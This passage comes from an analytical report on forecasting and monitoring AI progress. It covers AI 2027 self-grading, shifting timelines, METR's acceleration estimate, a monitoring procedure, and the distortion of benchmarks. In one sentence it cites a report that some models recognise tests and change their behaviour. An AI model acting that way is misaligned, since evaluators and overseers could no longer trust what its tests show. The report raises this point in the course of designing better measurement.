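| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Far behind | Ahead, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right |
| Compute | Mostly on pace | – |

The time horizon has two February grades because the team had circulated a graph that contained an error. Progress was 1.04x as fast as a typical path in the team's model and 0.66x as fast as the path on the graph. The lower grade is fairer because readers in 2025 had only the graph. The nine-hour figure in the last column is approximate because it comes from Naam's comparison of benchmark-based horizons with those on OpenAI's own tasks, but it is still far below the scenario's 120 working hours.

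The research item went from the worst score to ahead of the forecast within nine months, mainly because nobody measures it well. When the team wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The team later decided that its starting figure had been too high, and that AI's effect in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for early 2025. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a co-author of the scenario attributed the item's 17% score mostly to this correction rather than to slow growth.

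The forecasters did fairly well on their qualitative predictions. They correctly expected companies to market agents as personal assistants that few people would use, while specialised coding agents caught on. They also expected the leading developer to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by their own later estimate the lead was at most two months. Some predictions were too easy to earn much credit. For example, the scenario has developers train models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, which the forecasters acknowledge developers already did when the scenario was published.

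In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of items. They named public awareness of AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026. The scenario was roughly right that China's best models would be about six months behind.

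### When forecasters grade themselves

The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and listed its misses, but its result still depended on how it averaged the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the first method because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which it considers less central than capability. That reason is sensible, and the method gave the less flattering score, but the team chose it after seeing the results instead of fixing the weights in April 2025.

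Grading forecasts in words leaves even more room for judgement. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, says Kokotajlo got everything right, but then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, as he had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. The scenario may still have been impressive for its time, but we can't tell how impressive without a score or a baseline.

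Forecasters who worked on the same project also disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected. It is too early to know which of them was right, and no outside body has taken on the job of scoring them.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project regularly updates its forecast dates for several AI milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it to write code. A superhuman AI researcher would let a company replace all its human researchers and still do better than a rival team of the best people working without AI. The last milestone is AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Eli Lifland changed his forecast dates for this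 last milestone as follows.

| Forecast made | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | – |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the team's model; METR's trial |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | METR's new tasks; strong results from new models |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new methods, based on programmers' speed-up and on revenue |
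| November 2026 | Team's chance of reaching it before 2028: 35–65% | METR's report on Anthropic |

Four of these five changes came at least partly from the team revising its methods or assumptions, not only from new readings of an indicator. The April 2026 change had both causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He explained that he had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement means about 1.6 fewer doublings, or six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of the roughly year-and-a-half shift came from his judgement about what an automated coder needs.

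Newspapers exaggerated how much the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecasts in 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project complained of substantial errors in coverage by *The Guardian* and others. Reporters had compared the team's old mode, the most likely year, with its new median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The two can differ by years even within one forecast. For example, if the chance is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030.

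In August 2026 the team felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. This agreement is weak evidence because he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Less than three months later, they concluded that their model had been wrong.

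METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up of overall progress due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That scenario had AI speeding up software research alone by 1.9x by the end of 2026, which would raise the overall pace to about 1.45x if software accounts for half of all progress. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a reading of 1.7x or more by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

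The team reached the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which had a median of February 2027. This second approach is less convincing because the model had given METR's estimate less than a 4% chance, which is evidence against the model as well as against slow progress. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion, so the remaining simulations may contain the same mistake.

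### Was the team monitoring well or overreacting?

The November change was large, but it followed significant news. A forecaster who raised the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 55% would move the odds from 0.25 to 1.22, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. METR's finding surprised even well-informed people. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A ratio of 5 is defensible, though on the high side for one estimate that outsiders can't check.

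Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating their views too quickly, although he had earlier endorsed METR's findings. His strongest point is that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings offer no new evidence about whether slow-arriving data will make other fields hard for AI to master. This weakens the case for a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI in every field before 2028 more than the case for automated research.

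He also thinks the team credits AI with too much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of that compute would speed up progress 1.24x without extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects this to have happened, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, which is hard to explain if better internal models were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive lead.

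Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite criticism in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agrees that some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he thinks many of the updates should have come months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. If he is right, the forecasters were monitoring too few sources or discounting company statements too heavily.

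There is a mathematical test for overreaction. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that when a rational forecaster revises a probability over time, the squared changes should on average add up to

p × (1 − p)

by the time the question resolves, where p is the starting probability. Someone who starts at 20% thus has an average budget of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A jump to 55% uses 0.35², or about 0.12. Falling back to 20% would use the same again, for a total of 0.25, well over budget with the question still open.

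By this test, the jump in November 2026 is large but not yet excessive. A similar-sized reversal in 2027 would suggest that the team had been reacting to noise, though a single forecaster can exceed the test's limit through bad luck. The earlier swings matter less than they seem to, because moving a median from 2031 to 2035 and back to 2033 may change the probability of arrival before 2028 by only a few percentage points.

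The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved 37 years earlier between 2020 and early 2026, mostly in one direction. Rational forecasts should not drift predictably, because anyone who expects to move their forecast earlier next year should move it now. If anything, the median should move slightly later each year the event doesn't happen. The long drift suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to indicators that all pointed the same way. But it may also reflect a run of real surprises, and nobody can score the predicted date itself until the question resolves.

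### Direction, rate and date

Nearly all of these forecasts got the direction right, but that shows little skill because every indicator has risen for a decade. It would mean more in a comparison with forecasters who had predicted a plateau.

Forecasts of the rate of progress have been most accurate when they used an index that combines many tests. The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index implied a gain of about 13 points a year, and the actual rate up to GPT-6 Astra was about 16. Single benchmarks have been much less predictable, with forecasts both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

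Someone who forecasts benchmark scores accurately can still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But it also notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still choose a late date because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Benchmark results therefore test only part of the disagreement about dates.

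Forecasts of when something will happen have the weakest record. A 50% score on MATH was forecast to take four years and came three years early, and the most important dates in *AI 2027* have not arrived yet. Confident predictions that were not based on a measured trend have done no better. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025. It also rates as false a prediction, made with 60% confidence, that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025.

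There have been very few independent tests. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks both resolved forecasts and independent validation of its influential models. This section has graded about a dozen predictions, but many of their outcomes share a cause. The misses on MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad both reflect unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics, and three of the others depend on METR's tasks. Grouped by cause, the predictions amount to perhaps five separate tests. Even if a method had passed four out of five, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 28% to 99%.

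## How should a monitoring programme be run?

Whoever runs a monitoring programme should settle its definitions, expected readings, responses and scoring rules before the data arrive.

### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose a government institute employs 20 people to test AI systems. It would need 60 if AI progress accelerated, and recruiting and training the extra staff would take nine months. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

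1. Name the decision. The institute must choose when to start recruiting. Recruiting early costs $4 million, while a shortage of testers during an acceleration would cost $10 million. Recruiting is worthwhile if the probability of acceleration exceeds 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.
2. Write the scenarios. Progress slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, with starting probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. (A real programme should add "something else".)
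3. Choose a few indicators from different links of the chain, so that one cause is less likely to move them all.
4. Record the reading that each scenario predicts, with a date and an exact source.
5. Set thresholds and attach an action to each. At 35% the institute reserves the budget and writes job descriptions. At 40% it starts recruiting.
6. Fix review dates that suit the data. Large companies publish accounts about a month after each quarter ends, so reviews in mid-February, May, August and November would all have new figures.
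7. Log each update and score it. The log holds the reading, the old and new probabilities and the reason for the change, so that others can audit it, as the National Research Council's 2010 design also required.

Moving from 30% to 40% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A low threshold makes sense here because a shortage of testers would do more harm than unnecessary recruiting. An action that is expensive or hard to reverse needs a higher threshold. The threshold must also leave time to act. If the institute waited for an event showing it already needed 60 testers, the testers would arrive nine months late.

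For scoring, a common choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over all outcomes of (probability given − result)²

Each forecast can be scored by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and the results, where the result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose the institute gave a 20% chance to a yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index of less than 11 points, 50% to a rise of 11 to 20, and 30% to a larger one. If the index rose 17 points, the score would be 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38, which is better than the 0.67 from giving all three outcomes equal probabilities. One result proves little, but dozens would show whether the institute is usually overconfident.

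### Six indicators and what to expect from them

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Lag | Latest reading | Main way of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four largest data-centre companies | Company accounts | Quarterly | About a month | $207bn in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year | Higher prices raise it without adding compute |
| AI compute sold | Epoch AI | Quarterly | One to three months | Growing 2.5x a year | Counts peak speed, not usable compute |
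| Capabilities index, best public model | Epoch AI | When models appear | Weeks after release, longer after training | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Leaves out unreleased models |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours | OpenAI | Irregular | About a month | 35% in October 2026 | Researchers choose which tasks to delegate |
| Anthropic's pace of progress compared with before October 2025 | METR | One study so far | About a week | 1.9x in October 2026 | Outsiders can't check most of the evidence |
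| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Accounts and press reports | Quarterly | One to two months | About $27bn in the third quarter of 2026 | Changes with prices as well as capability |

The institute would then write down what it expects by autumn 2027. These figures are illustrative too:

| Indicator | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, yearly growth | 10% | 60% | 80% |
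| Compute sold, yearly growth | 1.7x | 2.4x | 2.7x |
| Capabilities index, yearly gain | 7 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| OpenAI agents' success | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| Anthropic's pace | 1.3x | 2x | 4x |
| Combined revenue, yearly growth | 1.5x | 3x | 5x |

The compute row follows from the spending row if a dollar buys 1.5x as much compute each year, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. They distinguish a slowdown from the other scenarios fairly well, but they are much worse at distinguishing "continues" from "accelerates", because AI could speed up research without unusual growth in chip sales. The next three rows distinguish those two scenarios better, though they also overlap, since all three depend mainly on how well models do technical work.

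METR's time horizon is left out because it closely tracks the capabilities index and would add little information. An institute that cared mostly about long software tasks could reasonably use the time horizon instead of the index.

### Telling a changed trend from noise

A few new models can make a steady trend look faster or slower. Suppose the index has long risen 14 points a year and the best models typically fall about 2 points above or below the trend line. If an analyst fits a new line to recent models only, then

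standard error of the slope = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean)

with dates in years. Three models spread evenly over six months give a standard error of 5.7 points a year, and six models over a full year give 2.4. If the pace rose from 14 to 21 points a year, the change would be 1.2 standard errors after six months, which could easily be chance. After a year it would be 2.9, which probably isn't.

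Ho and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on simulated data. In a typical simulation, the abilities of AI models rose 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone and fitted two joined straight lines to the abilities of the best models, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. The method signals an acceleration if the ratio of the second line's slope to the first's exceeds a set threshold.

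With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The amount of noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

The method also signalled an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38), even if the method detected every real acceleration. That would raise the institute's probability of acceleration from 30% to 53%. If the method detected only 60% of real accelerations, the ratio would be 1.6, barely enough for the institute to start recruiting.

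Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Four independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 14%, would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time (1 − 0.86⁴). The real figure would be lower for quarterly checks because they share much of their data. An analyst should still decide in advance how often to run the test.

On real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. The researchers had set the threshold at 2, so this near-doubling did not count as an acceleration. Adding sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. An analyst should record the ratio as well as whether it crossed the threshold.

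The detection delay of two to three months is probably optimistic, because the simulated scores came from the same formula that the program later fitted, and the pace changed abruptly on a single date. The test on real data used the whole series in hindsight, so it doesn't show when an observer in 2024 would have noticed the change.

Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The institute could first check whether the source had changed its own method, then whether the alarm persisted at the next review and whether an indicator with a different cause had also moved.

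### When the series itself changes

When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Some of the old tasks were confusing or easy to cheat on, and others had scoring errors. METR published the old and new estimates side by side:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
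| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

An analyst who had logged the old estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5 and then added the new estimate for Opus 4.5 would report 2.3x growth between the two models. The growth is 2.1x if both estimates are old and 1.5x if both are new. A single conversion factor wouldn't correct the mismatch, because the new estimates range from 0.4 to 1.55 times the old ones.

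METR also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions of the software. The software explained relatively little of the overall change, but it could still matter for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with one version and 164 minutes with the other.

METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models. For the trend since 2019, it joined the old readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. But the revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and the recent trend matters more to someone looking for an acceleration.

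In March, METR then fixed a modelling error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress. More revisions were inevitable, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new tasks as nearly saturated.

A model's score on the capabilities index can change even if nobody retests the model, because each new calculation estimates all models and benchmarks together. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, adding older data changed GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 2.61. Leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks produced trend estimates between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Benchmarks can also change. Epoch AI found that OSWorld, which tests how well AI uses computers, is not stable over time, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

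A few rules prevent most of the resulting errors:

- Save a dated copy of every reading, with the version and test settings. METR helps by keeping both versions of its series online, along with its code and raw data.
- Calculate each growth rate from a single version.
- If the source can't remeasure old models, compare the versions on models that appear in both. Then report the trend with and without the joined readings.
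- Score each forecast on the version it named, and give the result on the new version beside it.
- After a revision, recalculate the probabilities from the start with the corrected readings. Adding the revision as a new observation would mistake a change of method for a change in AI.

### Measures that people can distort

A benchmark becomes less informative once developers have a reason to raise the score directly. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported scores with ten on which they had not. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the measured pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference may be chance. The result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only 19 benchmarks, and developers can train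 for a benchmark without reporting their scores. A programme should repeat this comparison every year and include some benchmarks on which developers don't report scores.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which can also distort results. Comparing test scores with results from ordinary work, such as OpenAI's records of research tasks, would help reveal when models behave differently in tests.

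Unreleased models cause a different error. If companies always released models two months after training them, the public series would be two months late but would show the right growth rate. If the delay grew from two months to five over a year, the series would show only nine months of progress for that year, and a true gain of 15 points would look like about 11. An analyst could mistake a more cautious release policy for a slowdown in AI progress.

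Infobae reports that Anthropic's own estimate of its acceleration, 1.7x, was lower than METR's 1.9x because Anthropic's left out internal models. A monitoring programme should therefore keep separate series for released and internal models, and record when training ended wherever a company reveals it.

Self-reported figures are more trustworthy when outsiders can repeat the measurement. Epoch AI checked developers' claims about GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that they reported recent models' scores accurately. This is only weak evidence about internal figures, such as the share of code that AI writes, because outsiders can't measure them. The monitoring team should mark such figures as self-reported in its log, give them less weight, and compare them with audited accounts or independent tests when these become available.

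Companies can also mislead by publishing accurate figures selectively. Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities, using data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparably detailed data. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, so the apparent conflict between the two may partly reflect a difference between companies. To guard against selective disclosure, an analyst can list what each company had published at the last review and note any series that has since stopped. The analyst should ask the company about a missing update, though it isn't proof of bad news.

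### Should disclosure be compulsory?

OpenAI argues for compulsory reporting because the public can't discuss the risks and the necessary safeguards without knowing how much AI is speeding up its own development. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) lists mandatory monitoring and reporting among measures worth taking however fast AI progresses. Common rules would make it harder for a company to publish a data series only while the results looked good.

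Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a monitoring programme would cost. METR's study of one company took eleven weeks, which suggests that frequent independent checks of every large developer would need many more evaluators. Routine figures would be cheaper to gather because companies already collect many of them, but a smaller developer might first have to build systems to measure them.

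Disclosure could also help competitors. Anthropic gave this as its reason for its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is a serious objection to publishing research methods, but a weaker one to publishing a growth rate or the share of spending that goes to AI agents, because those figures reveal less about how to copy the work.

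One compromise is to give evaluators the details in confidence and publish only a few figures with common definitions. METR's agreement with Anthropic was a voluntary version of this. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. Delaying publication would protect companies further but make the figures less useful. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, it would triple during a six-month delay.

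Figures that companies must report could also become targets. If a law required companies to report the share of tasks that agents complete, a company could change its figure by redefining a task. Regulators would need to set fixed definitions and audit a sample of the records.

### Two existing programmes

The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, began as an annual publication. The first edition came out in January 2025, and reasoning models quickly made parts of it out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% within the year. The time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Bengio and colleagues therefore published a "Key Update" that year instead of waiting for the next edition.

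Such updates give governments a recent summary that many experts have reviewed. They don't replace a monitoring programme, because each government still has to decide which readings would change its plans. According to the updates, people soon take new abilities for granted, which makes it difficult to judge the pace of progress. A log of earlier expectations helps with that problem.

The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that advises decision-makers, comes closer to the full procedure. Its outlook gives AI progress a 5% chance of reaching a plateau over 36 months, a 50% chance of continuing at its recent pace and a 45% chance of accelerating. AI tools scan for news, and human experts review the results. The institute plans monthly monitoring, quarterly reviews and a full revision each year. It aims to review the evidence within two weeks of any listed trigger event, and it publishes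 an explanation if a probability changes by more than five percentage points.

The schedule is sensible, but some readings still went out of date. The edition updated on 6 August 2026 still gave METR's doubling time as about seven months, although METR had published much faster recent trends in January. It also gave the largest data-centre companies' 2026 spending as over $600 billion in one place and over $350 billion in another. A date beside each reading would make such problems easier to spot.

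Some triggers also need tighter definitions. One is several AI companies reporting that AI writes most of their research code. The same document already cites reports that AI generates most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so this trigger had arguably occurred before anyone began to watch for it. Another is a major safety incident, which the document counts as evidence for a plateau. But the appliedAI Institute defines its scenarios solely by the speed of technical progress, and an incident could slow the use of AI without slowing its development.

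Under the five-point rule, whether evidence of similar strength requires an announcement depends on the starting probability. Raising "accelerates" from 45% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, while raising "plateau" from 5% to 10% takes about 2.1. Several smaller changes could also add up without requiring an announcement. The institute could fix both problems by setting the threshold as a likelihood ratio and measuring changes from the last published forecast.
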